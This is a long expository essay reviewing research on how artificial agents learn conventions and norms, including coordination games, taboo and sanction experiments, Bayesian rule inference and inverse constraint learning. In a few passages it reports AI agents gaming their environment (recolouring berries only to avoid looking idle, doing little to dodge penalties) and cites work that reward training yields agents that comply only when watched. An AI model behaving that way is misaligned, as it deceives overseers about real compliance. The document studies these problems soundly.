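In a second game, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go there. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and agents from separately trained pairs did not understand each other. The code is not a language in LaCroix's sense, because its symbols do not combine, although Lerer and Peysakhovich call it one. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, which only has to match three goals to three symbols. A listener also has to find its way to the landmark, and training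 it took both imitation and self-play.

The third game was a stag hunt. Two agents could each collect plants, worth 1, or step on a stag together for 5 each. Hunting alone earned nothing, so agents trained by ordinary self-play gave up on it early and did not learn to hunt together in any run. Learners given a moderate number of observations from agents that did hunt often joined them, reaching a better convention than they would have found by themselves.

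The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention. This is plausible for driving on the left, but less so for habits that vary from person to person. All three tests also used trained agents as partners rather than people.

### Do the agents' conventions match people's?

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) later used human data in a similar way in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They first trained a network to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving, then trained a second network by self-play for the equivalent of about 60 years of driving. The second network gained a point for reaching its destination, lost one for colliding or leaving the road, and was penalized for departing from what the first network would do.

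The car trained by self-play without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of test drives. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 0.7%, and more data made little difference. A rival system that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6% of drives. The self-play car without human data tended to push through narrow gaps, while the one with human data waited for others to pass. However, adding the 30 minutes of data raised the share of drives in which the car left the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

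The other road users in this test were recordings, so they could not react to the car, for example by braking. All the simulated cars also started from recorded positions, which presumably gave even the car without human data some hint of which side of the road people use.

Hanabi is a harder test of conventions. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour or number. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found that an agent whose self-play was not tied to human games drifted away from human-like conventions and coordinated poorly with agents that had kept closer to them. Its partners in that comparison were again trained agents. *The Convention Gap* (2026) draws on 2,040 games that 228 people played with one of three AI programs. But designers wrote those programs' strategies, so the games can't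 show how people would cope with conventions that agents had developed among themselves.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compare how people and trained agents each play among themselves. They calculate how often a play should fail if hints have only their literal meaning, and subtract how often it does fail. If plays should fail 40% of the time but fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points, and the players are probably reading more into the hints. Agents at the first of five levels learn to take hints literally, and those at each later level can read more into them. The gap was 1.6 points at the first level, 21.7 at the fifth and 26.2 for people.

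Most of the remaining difference came from hints about one card that signal a player to play another. When players had just received such a colour hint, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for the fifth-level agents. Yet these agents averaged 24.2, compared with 18.5 in the human games, so they did not need the people's conventions to play well with each other. The people came from an online community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players.

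## How do agents learn norms from punishment?

In the driving games, both drivers lose points as soon as they collide, so each can tell that its last choice went badly. Many norms concern acts whose harm comes much later. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of maize, which has harmful long-term health effects unless people soak it in an alkaline solution before eating it. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it, often without knowing why. A person who stopped soaking it would have trouble tracing a later illness to that change, but could learn from a neighbour's disapproval the same day.

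### A poison that works slowly

The numbers in this example come from Köster and colleagues' experiment, except for how often the agent eats and how soon another agent punishes it. An agent gets 4 points for each berry. One colour of berry is poisonous. It also gives 4 points, but from 100 steps after the agent eats it, every berry gives only 1. The discount factor is 0.99, so a point 100 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, now. If the agent eats a berry every 10 steps, it loses 3 points at step 100, another 3 at step 110, and so on. Discounted to the moment it ate the poisonous berry, these losses add up to about 11.5 points, which is more than the 4 it gained, so an agent that knew about them would avoid the berry.

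But the agent has to find out by trial and error, and it eats nine other berries before the poison sets in. The harmless one it ate at step 90 looks much worse than the poisonous one, because the same losses start only 10 steps after it and add up to about 28 points. The agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions caused a later gain or loss, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Over a great many repetitions, an ideal learner could notice which colour always comes before the losses.

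Now suppose another agent sees it eat the poisonous berry and, 5 steps later, punishes it with a loss of 35 points. Discounted to the moment of eating, that penalty is 35 × 0.99⁵ = 33.3 points. The agent has eaten nothing else in between, so it can learn to avoid the berry without ever connecting it with the poison. The punishment does not have to be certain. If other agents punish a share q of these acts, eating the berry seems to be worth 4 − 33.3q, which is below zero once q is more than about 12%. If they punish less often than that because they are clumsy or inattentive, the learner will go on eating.

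### Two taboos are better than one

Köster and colleagues gave this problem to agents in a small world of 33 by 12 squares, with berries of 24 colours. The berries were plentiful, so the agents did not need to compete. Each population had twelve agents, and eight of them played in each episode of 1,000 steps. An agent could move, turn, or fire a "punishing beam" at another agent nearby. Its neural network started from random values and received only the coloured squares around it as input, so the agents learned without language in all three senses.

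The researchers decided which berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see its own mark. The mark disappeared once somebody punished it. Firing the beam had these effects:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

In five populations, no berry was taboo. In fifteen, only the poisonous berry was taboo, and in another fifteen, both the poisonous berry and a harmless one were taboo.

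The agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo. The time they spent poisoned then fell quickly, and after the initial learning the group earned more in total than it did without the taboo, even though every punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points or more.

Populations with both the useful taboo and a taboo on a harmless berry earned significantly more than those with only the useful one in the fourth, fifth and sixth tenths of training, although the result for the sixth tenth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. They earned more even though the extra taboo denied the agents good food and gave them more reasons to punish one another. Köster and colleagues report no significant benefit later in training, so the extra taboo seems to have made the agents learn faster without making them better off in the end.

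The explanation starts from the order in which the agents learned. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then punished marked ones more and more often. They began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments became rarer because there was less to punish.

To punish, an agent has to spot a marked agent, get close and aim. These skills are the same whichever taboo berry the other agent ate, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, although they have to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. Suppose the eight agents eat 480 berries in an episode early in training, spread evenly over the 24 colours. One taboo would then give them 20 violations to practise on, and two would give them 40. With two taboos, the agents become competent punishers sooner, so eating the poisonous berry stops being worthwhile sooner. Late in training, agents with two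 taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although twice as many taboo berries were available.

Differences between the populations fit this explanation, but not perfectly. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39 and not statistically significant. Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually, putting each in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos were more inclined to punish the marked agent and to avoid the poisonous berry. The researchers controlled which populations had the extra taboo, so the conclusion that it helped is well supported. The explanation that it helped through practice is a reasonable inference from the timing and these tests.

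The agents avoided taboo berries even in the empty room, where nobody could punish them. They behaved better than the care robot, which would push into the queue whenever the snack was worth the penalty. But their avoidance may be only a habit, since they could not learn during the test and so never found out that the room was safe. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training by reward and penalty generally produces agents that comply only under certain conditions, rather than treating norms as limits on what they may do.

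### Testing whether a group enforces its rules

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) suggest in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that arbitrary norms may also help agents that already know how to punish, by letting them find out with little loss whether a group still enforces its rules.

Their example of such norms comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm afterwards. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long, while other men's are at most 1.7 metres, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A robot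 that inferred only what makes an arrow fly would probably skip the smoking and use whatever feathers it found. Its arrows would work well but break the norms of the Awá, who attach religious meaning to these practices.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, agents in groups of 100 know all the rules but are unsure how many of their neighbours will enforce them. Agents meet in pairs, with one as the possible victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is arbitrary, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Agents can leave the group for good, after which they gain and lose nothing. Before any deductions from these payoffs, agents do better on average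 by staying if more than half the members are punishers.

Each agent counts the punishers and non-punishers it meets and uses the counts to estimate the share of punishers. In a settled group the counts start at 30 and 20, so the estimate is 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or 0.59. Resetting the counts to 1.2 and 0.8 imitates a shock to people's confidence. The estimate is still 0.6, but a single non-punisher now lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and the agent may leave a group that works well. If nine rules in ten are arbitrary, the agent will on average have nine meetings in which it risks almost nothing for each one that matters. After it meets six punishers in ten meetings, its estimate is 7.2/12, which is again 0.6, but the estimate now rests on more evidence, so a single non-punisher would lower it less.

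About 75% of the groups in which nine rules in ten were arbitrary survived 250 time steps after such a shock, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the researchers lowered the true share of punishers to 40%, the groups with many arbitrary rules collapsed sooner, which benefited their members because they were losing by staying.

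The rules must take little from punishers' payoffs, though, because punishers lose a small amount at every meeting by signaling what they are. With 60% punishers, a victim under an important rule gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. An agent is the victim half the time, so each important meeting is worth 0.1 to it. If nine rules in ten are arbitrary, a punisher signals ten times for each important meeting. At 0.02 per signal, it loses 0.2, twice the gain, and groups like this collapsed quickly in the simulations. At 0.0005 per signal, it loses only 0.005. In a settled group, where everyone already knows how many punishers there are, the arbitrary rules bring no benefit to offset the loss.

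Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an agent could mistakenly treat every enforced rule as equally important. In an emergency, it might then compromise on safety as readily as on the dress code. Köster's agents have this problem. Until they connect the poisonous berry with the poison, the two taboos look the same to them, because breaking either one brings the same mark and penalty.

But an agent that ignored arbitrary norms altogether might do harm as well. If many cars on a road are machines that never react to a breach of etiquette, human drivers get fewer signs of whether the important rules still hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility without testing it. Neither simulation shows that human societies have arbitrary norms for these reasons. (Researchers also use arbitrary norms to test language models, and the tests in *Reading the Room* use 48 of them.)

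### Learning what the group disapproves of

Köster's agents could all see from a mark which of them had committed a violation, so they did not have to work out what counted as one. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed this help in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. In their games, an act is a violation only if the group tends to punish it, and each agent has to learn which acts those are from the record of who punished whom.

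Sixteen agents play the berry game, in which red, green and blue berries grow at 384 sites. Agents can replant a site in another colour. Berries of a colour grow faster the more sites have that colour, so the sites produce three times as much when they all have one colour as when the three colours have equal shares. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. To do well, the group has to settle on one colour, and some agents have to replant sites, although they would all rather eat. In the other game, agents eat apples, which grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

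An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and turns grey if it eats without working. Agents can also fire a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

Whenever one agent could hit another, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. All the agents receive a record of every such decision, along with what the deciding agent could see just before making it. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates from one picture how likely the group is to punish the agent shown.

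The agent then earns a bonus for punishing as the group does. In the berry game, it gains 0.2 points for firing when its classifier predicts disapproval, loses 0.4 for firing when the classifier does not, and gets nothing for not firing. In the cleaning game, the gain is 1 point and the loss is 2. The agent gets no bonus for complying, but it learns to comply to avoid being frozen and losing points.

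A small accident can grow into a norm. Suppose the agents fire at random at first and happen to hit grey agents in 30 of 1,000 chances and red agents in 20 of 1,000. Shots are rare, so Vinitsky and colleagues give shots and decisions not to fire equal weight in training. Grey agents make up 60% of the agents hit but only 49.7% of those spared, so the classifier's best estimate for grey is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.497), or about 0.55. For red it is about 0.44. The dividing line in these games is 0.5, so firing at a grey agent now brings a bonus and firing at a red one brings a penalty. The agents then fire at grey ones more often, which moves the classifier's estimates further from 0.5, and the initial difference of one percentage point grows into a norm against idling.

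Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier or the bonus. They ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In the berry game, groups with the classifier came to grow, on average, more than half their berries in a single colour. In both games, groups with the classifier earned more in total, counting the penalty for being hit but not the bonus. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from a change in who got hit.

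The researchers then changed the agents' design, using the cleaning game:

| Change | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | An early peak, then a rapid fall |
| Agents learn only from sanctions they see themselves | Lower than with public sanctions, but higher than without a classifier |
| The bonus and the penalty are both 0.9 | Slightly lower, but still higher than without a classifier |

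The need to stop the classifier's training is a serious weakness. In the main experiments the researchers froze it after a set number of steps, chosen by checking when its accuracy passed 90%. They aren't sure why this is necessary. One possibility is that once the agents stop breaking a norm, the classifier gets no more examples of violations and loses its ability to recognize them. An agent with a frozen classifier will keep punishing the same behavior even if the group's norms change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that cannot keep up with changing norms may help to perpetuate the old ones.

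The classifier also depends on visible traces of past behaviour, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to the chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie. An agent's colour shows what it has been doing, so one picture is enough, but a single picture of a queue does not show who pushed in. In an early version, the agents learned to exploit these traces by quickly recolouring berries just to avoid looking idle, and the designers changed the rules for turning grey to prevent this.

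Agents shoot to express disapproval, but also to get a rival away from a berry. The classifier counts both kinds of shot in the same way.

Learning from sanctions is harder when no colour marks the violation. Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch with a penalty for each violation. The networks finished a task without breaking the norm in only 8 to 13% of tests on a familiar floor plan and 2% on a new one. One type of network completed every task when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only 11% of tasks when the penalties applied, perhaps because it had learned to avoid them by doing very little.

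### Who pays for the punishing?

Both experiments make punishment rewarding, which avoids one of the main puzzles about human norms. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish wrongdoers benefit everybody, including those who behave well but leave the punishing to others. These people get the same benefit without the burden of punishing, so the punishers should tend to lose out.

In Köster's simulated world, an agent loses 20 points when it fires the beam, and another agent's poisoning harms no one else. Without a bonus, an agent would have no reason to punish. The designers give it 35 points for hitting a marked agent, a net gain of 15. Agents gave up punishing fastest in the populations without taboos, where there was no such bonus. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their agents a "hefty reward" for punishing whatever the researchers had classified as a violation.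 Their experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a taboo when they are rewarded for it, but not how such rewards arise. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) notes the same shortcut in some other methods, which assume that punishing brings a positive incentive.

Vinitsky's bonus is smaller and less specific. It rewards every agent for punishing what the others punish, but the designers do not decide which acts are wrong. They argue that people have a similar motive. They also assume that every agent can see all sanctions and recognize them as sanctions, though learning from private observation alone still helped.

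A sanction also has to matter to the agent that receives it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. It was instructed to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. Penalties did matter to the agents in the berry games, because they were trained to increase their total reward and a penalty lowered it.

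### Enforcing a bad norm

Neither method includes a check on whether a norm is beneficial. Köster's agents earn points for punishing anyone with a mark, whatever the mark is for. Suppose the designers had made a berry worth 20 points taboo instead of the poisonous one. An agent that ate it and was punished 5 steps later would net 20 − 33.3 = −13.3 points. The agents should learn to avoid the best food in their world, and to earn 15 points by punishing anyone who eats it. The researchers did not run this experiment, but they did test a milder version, a taboo on a harmless berry, and the agents learned to obey it.

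In Vinitsky's berry game, some groups settled on planting blue, a bad norm that nobody designed. Blue is nobody's favourite colour, so every agent gets 1 point a berry. If the group had settled on red, half the agents would get 2 and the other half would still get 1. But an agent that starts planting red in a blue field is more likely to get hit, and its few red berries grow slowly.

Even so, blue is probably better than no norm. When the three colours are evenly mixed, an agent that eats whatever it finds gets 4/3 of a point per berry, but the berries grow only a third as fast as in a wholly blue field. If the reward from a wholly blue field is 1, the reward from the mixed field is about 0.44 and from a wholly red one 1.5 on average. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in other games their agents might always settle on harmful or deeply unfair norms.

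People also enforce norms that leave everybody worse off. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), groups of four could put money into a common pot that shrank it. Each unit contributed returned 0.2 to every member, or 0.8 in all, so keeping the money was best for both the individual and the group. Without punishment, people contributed an average of 0.7 units a round. When they could pay to punish one another, they contributed an average of 3.4, and each earned 10.8 units less over the whole experiment. Most of the punishment came from people who had contributed more than the others and fell on those who had contributed less. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (Kamijo, Kira and Nitta, 2020) found that letting people reward one another can also increase wasteful contributions.

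When asked why they had punished, people in Abbink's experiment mostly mentioned fairness or getting others to contribute. In a follow-up, the researchers showed the instructions to new participants and paid them for guessing the others' most common rating of how appropriate each contribution was. More than half rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate". Some of these participants also saw how an earlier group had played, including its punishments. The more punishment they saw, the more harshly they judged people who contributed nothing. Vinitsky's classifier would presumably have learned much the same thing from the same record.

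## Can an agent work out the rule behind what others do?

A newcomer to a college who sees everyone walk round a lawn may start doing the same. This could be just a habit, like the one Köster's agents had of avoiding taboo berries. Or the newcomer may have guessed that there is a rule against walking on the grass. If so, she can also keep off a lawn she has never seen before, notice when a visitor breaks the rule, and stop believing in the rule if she sees half the college picnicking on the grass.

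The philosophical essay *Naïve normativity* argues that people can understand how things are done in their community without first recognising a rule, and can extract rules from their practices later. The agents built by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead start with possible rules and use other agents' behaviour to work out which ones are in force.

### From a detour to a rule

The designers give each agent a list of 68 candidate rules, made up of 31 prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples in someone else's territory, and 37 obligations. A learner starts by giving each rule a 5% chance of being in force. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. Some candidates are odd, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

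To test a rule, the agent works out how others would probably act if they followed it, and how they would act if they only pursued their own interests. It assumes that they usually but not always choose the better option, much as in the model of walkers in the corridor.

Take the lawn, with some made-up costs. Crossing it costs a walker 1 unit of effort and going round costs 2. Without a rule, the probability of going round is exp(−2) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)), or 27%. If there is a rule, suppose that breaking it costs another 3 units. Crossing then costs 4, and the probability of going round rises to 88%. A walker who goes round is therefore about 3.3 times as likely to be seen if there is a rule as if there isn't. The agent updates the odds of the rule by Bayes' rule:

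new odds = old odds × (probability of the conduct with the rule / probability without it)

If an agent starts out giving the rule a 5% chance, seeing one walker go round the grass raises the probability to 15%. Four more walkers who do the same raise it to 36%, 65%, 86% and then 95%, the level at which an agent starts to obey a rule in some of the experiments. If a sixth walker cuts across the grass, the probability falls to 76%, because someone who follows the rule would do that only 12% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who doesn't.

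The walkers' detour is evidence of a rule only because the short cut would have been useful. Suppose crossing another lawn, off to one side, would cost 7 units when the ordinary path costs 2. Walkers would keep off it 99.3% of the time without a rule and 99.97% of the time with one. If a hundred people kept off this lawn, the probability of a rule would rise from 5% to only about 9%. By contrast, if going round the first lawn cost 3 units instead of 2, each person who did it would multiply the odds of a rule by about 6.

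The agent also has to know what the others want. This is easy in the simulation, where every agent gets 1 for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for acting. At a real college, people may walk round the lawn to look at the flower beds, and an agent that didn't know this would mistake this preference for a rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan make two more simplifications. Their agents assume that everyone else knows the rules for certain, so they don't have to infer what each of the others believes. They also update their belief in each rule as if it were the only one, because 68 rules can be combined in about 300 billion billion ways.

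Finally, the agent must act on its beliefs. It normally plans how to collect apples, and counts a loss of 1 for each prohibition it would break. When something triggers an obligation, it stops looking for apples and plans how to meet the obligation instead. If it is unsure of the rules, it can follow only those above the 95% threshold. Or it can draw a set of rules at random, with more likely rules drawn more often, follow them for a while and then draw again.

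In these experiments, the loss for breaking a rule is built in, and no agent punishes another. Vinitsky's agents had to learn to comply to avoid being hit, but these agents start with a motive to comply and only have to work out the rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that designers can often give machines this motive. They add that sanctions could fit into the same framework, both as evidence that a rule exists and as a reason to follow it.

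### Do people reason like this?

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested an earlier form of the idea on 200 people in the United States. (Tan is the Zhi-Xuan of the later paper.) After reading about a diner who left a tray on the table, participants thought it less likely that there was a norm of returning trays. Their estimate rose again if an onlooker then asked the diner to take the tray back. A Bayesian model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do predicted participants' judgements in this story and a similar one about litter, with an average correlation of 0.94.

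These were familiar norms, described in words. *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used wordless animations of unfamiliar cartoon characters that either moved in a straight line or jumped. Before seeing any movement, participants put the chance that there was a norm at about 50%. In one experiment with 32 people, the average estimate was 32% after one of the four characters had moved in a straight line, 57% after two had, 75% after three and 85% after all four.

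Bayes' rule predicted these judgements better than a simple count of the characters did. But Duan and colleagues took the probabilities for the formula from the participants' own answers, so the result shows that people's judgements are consistent with each other, not that they are accurate. The animations also gave no sign that jumping would have been easier or that anyone would mind it. A participant who saw four straight lines may therefore have inferred a custom, but called it a norm because the researchers had told them the task was about group norms.

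### Apples and a dirty river

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents live in a world where apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but cleaning it takes time away from eating. In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules from the list. The rules included bans on taking the last apples from a patch and on taking apples from someone else's territory. They also required the cleaner to clean the river and the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples.

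The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, while agents that learn by trial and error from sanctions need millions. It did badly on the farmer's duty to pay, to which it still assigned only a 40% probability at the end. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that there was no such duty, whereas a person might have seen that the farmer was trying.

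As the newcomer watched for longer, it learned more of the true rules but also came to believe in many rules that nobody was following. A quarter of the way through, it had learned 25% of the true rules, and 47% of the rules it believed in were true. By the end, it had learned 83% of the true rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were true (roughly four true rules and nine false ones).

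Some of the false rules overlapped with true ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% polluted also cleans it whenever it is more than 40% polluted, and a learner that judges each rule separately can end up believing both. Other false rules came from how the world worked. The newcomer learned that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, although the cleaner kept the river from ever getting that dirty. Presumably the false rule helped explain the cleaning, since agents that would have to stand still above 55% have a good reason to keep pollution below that level.

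The group earned more with the five rules than without them, and far fewer of its apple fields dried up. Cleaning made the biggest difference. The ban on stripping patches had little effect, perhaps because the agents could otherwise have eaten the apples it saved for later.

### Rules that last and rules from nowhere

In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. Six agents lived at a time, two in each role, and three of the original six knew the rules. The ban on taking too many apples applied to everyone, so a newcomer had five others to learn from, and the ban survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as the first newcomer had needed to learn most of its rules.

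A new cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Every 10 steps, the agents also redrew the rules they would follow, which made long tasks hard to finish. Suppose a farmer is 80% sure that it must pay the cleaner, and needs 30 steps to catch up with the cleaner. The chance that the farmer draws this rule three times in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%. It gives up about half the time, and any agent watching then becomes less sure that the duty exists.

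Rules could also arise among three agents that started with no shared rules. With 68 candidate rules, each with a 5% probability, an agent that draws rules at random begins by following three or four of them to try them out. The others assume, wrongly at first, that it knows the rules, so they take its experiments as evidence and become more likely to follow the same rules, which helps those rules become shared.

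Many of the rules that arose this way were arbitrary. In about 8 of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that they must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted, and in about 6 that they must not move while facing east. They also agreed in about 8 runs on a useful duty to clean the river. Breaking a rule they believed in always carried a penalty, so they had a reason to keep even a harmful one. The agents didn't react to each other's violations, so these are social norms only in a weak sense.

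### Inferring what is forbidden

Roboticists have developed a related method that uses demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they follow, meaning things they must not or cannot do (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but the learner usually knows the reward already and looks for whatever stops people from getting more of it. Knowing the reward matters because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

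Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, predict what people would do without any constraint, then look for the ban that would rule out the largest share of these predicted paths without ruling out any path that somebody took. Suppose the model expects 60% of walkers to cross the lawn, 2% to trample through a flower bed and 38% to go round, but everyone goes round. Banning the lawn raises the predicted share who go round to 38 / 40, or 95%, while banning only the flower bed raises it to 39%. The method therefore adds the ban on the lawn first. It stops there if also banning the flower bed would improve the prediction too little, since the model expected few people to walk through it anyway.

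The same thing happened in one of the simulations. The true rules banned a diagonal move away from the goal, but the method missed this rule because no sensible agent would have made that move anyway.

Scobee and Sastry also analysed other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as blocked. It does not distinguish a barrier from a norm, so it would have given the same answer if the middle had been empty and everyone had agreed to keep out of it.

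It also doesn't tolerate exceptions. A single walker cutting across the lawn would rule out the ban completely, whereas the Bayesian learner only became less sure. This is a serious limitation for social norms, since people break most of them now and then.

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers constraints from people with different tastes. In one example, one simulated walker likes grass and another likes rocks, but neither ever steps in the water. The method learned both tastes and marked the water as forbidden, along with some ordinary squares that neither walker had visited. Allowing for two tastes instead of one explained the walkers' paths slightly better but made little difference to how accurately the method found the forbidden squares. The method also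 has to be told in advance how many kinds of walker there are.

A learner can also look for better evidence. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses where a demonstration should start and end to reveal more about the constraint. At the college, this would mean asking someone to walk between two doors on opposite sides of the lawn.

But even good demonstrations may not reveal the rule. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that methods for inferring constraints from demonstrations learn to avoid every situation in which breaking the rule has become inevitable. Suppose a car on a narrow track needs 20 metres to stop. A careful driver never gets closer than that to a fallen tree at full speed, so the method learns that being closer at that speed is forbidden, although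 the real rule is only not to hit the tree. A lorry that needs 40 metres would crash if it relied on this constraint, and a vehicle with better brakes would slow down too early. A robot that infers a constraint from watching people may have the same problem, because it moves differently from them.

### Rules the learner cannot express

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan chose the terms that make up the candidate rules, including apples, territory, dirt, the direction an agent is facing, its role, and how long ago it last paid somebody. They also had the experienced agents follow rules from among these candidates.

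The agents can't learn a rule that this vocabulary cannot express. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the evidence, so a rule that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however many walkers comply with it. For example, the vocabulary has no term for who arrived first, so these agents can't learn from watching queues that newcomers go to the back. They might instead settle on the nearest rule they can express. If people keep off the lawn only until new grass has grown, an agent with terms for lawns but not for new grass may conclude that nobody should ever walk there.

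The learner needs some limit on the rules it can infer. Scobee and Sastry point out that if a learner may forbid any combination of actions, the best explanation of what people did is always a ban on everything they didn't do. Their method avoids this by adding one simple ban at a time and stopping early.

A designer could instead supply many more terms. With 100 conditions and up to three in each rule, there are 166,750 possible rules. To expect the same number of true rules as before, the learner would have to start by giving each one a much smaller chance of being true, about 1 in 49,000. It would then need only 12 walkers, rather than 5, to become 95% sure about the lawn. The larger problem is that thousands of these rules would fit the walkers' behavior equally well. If everyone happened to be carrying a bag, for example, a ban on crossing the lawn with a bag would be one of them.

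An agent can also learn without a list. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish situations an expert gets into from those a reward-seeking agent gets into. Like Vinitsky's classifier, which learned from sanctions, it can learn distinctions that nobody has a term for. But it is hard to tell what rule a classifier has learned, whereas anyone who inspects Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can see that they have started to believe that facing east is banned.

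Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that without a symbolic, "language-like structure", norms would be hard to combine, apply to new cases, communicate and argue about. They accept that practices and rituals may be better learned as habits. So their agents get no language from the evidence or from earlier training, but they represent the rules in a language-like form.

People, like machines, may start with a built-in structure for rules. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025), in *The Institutional Stance*, argue that people understand social life partly through roles and the rules attached to them, and that a "generative grammar" lets them build new structures of this kind. They think this ability emerges early in development. In *Infants' recognition of social conventions*, eight- and nine-month-old babies expected a new member of a group to share an action only if they had already seen more than one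 member do it. Babies that age can hardly have learned this from being told. If Jara-Ettinger and Dunham are right, people can create new kinds of rule, while Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can only choose from 68.

The language models that Li and colleagues tested have no such list, but they learned the vocabulary for their guesses about the rule from text.

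## Which norms can be learned without language, and which are missed?

Animals and babies can't read, yet they learn a good deal about how to behave around others. Whether this counts as learning norms depends on what a norm-follower must be able to do. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary. Compliance means tending to do what one's group approves of and to avoid what it forbids. Enforcement means reacting well to people who do the approved thing and badly to those who don't. Commentary means saying what people ought to do.

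Heyes argues that compliance can develop through the same reinforcement learning that teaches a child to reach for a toy. A toddler who hands over a toy may get a hug, and another child who sees the hug can learn from it too. Victorian children, who had to stand whenever an adult came into the room, may at first have done so to get smiles and attention. With enough repetition, standing up becomes a habit. It may even become pleasant in itself, because the feeling of getting up has so often preceded a smile. The child then complies without expecting a smile or having a rule in mind, much as Köster's agents avoided taboo berries when no other agents were present.

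Enforcement can start even more simply. People and animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so a child who sees unusual behaviour feels uneasy and becomes less friendly towards whoever is doing it. Because approved behaviour is usually common, this reaction tends to punish norm violations, even though the child does not intend to punish anyone and has not classified the act as wrong. Children also learn by trial and error that "No!" and "Stop!" make other people change what they are doing.

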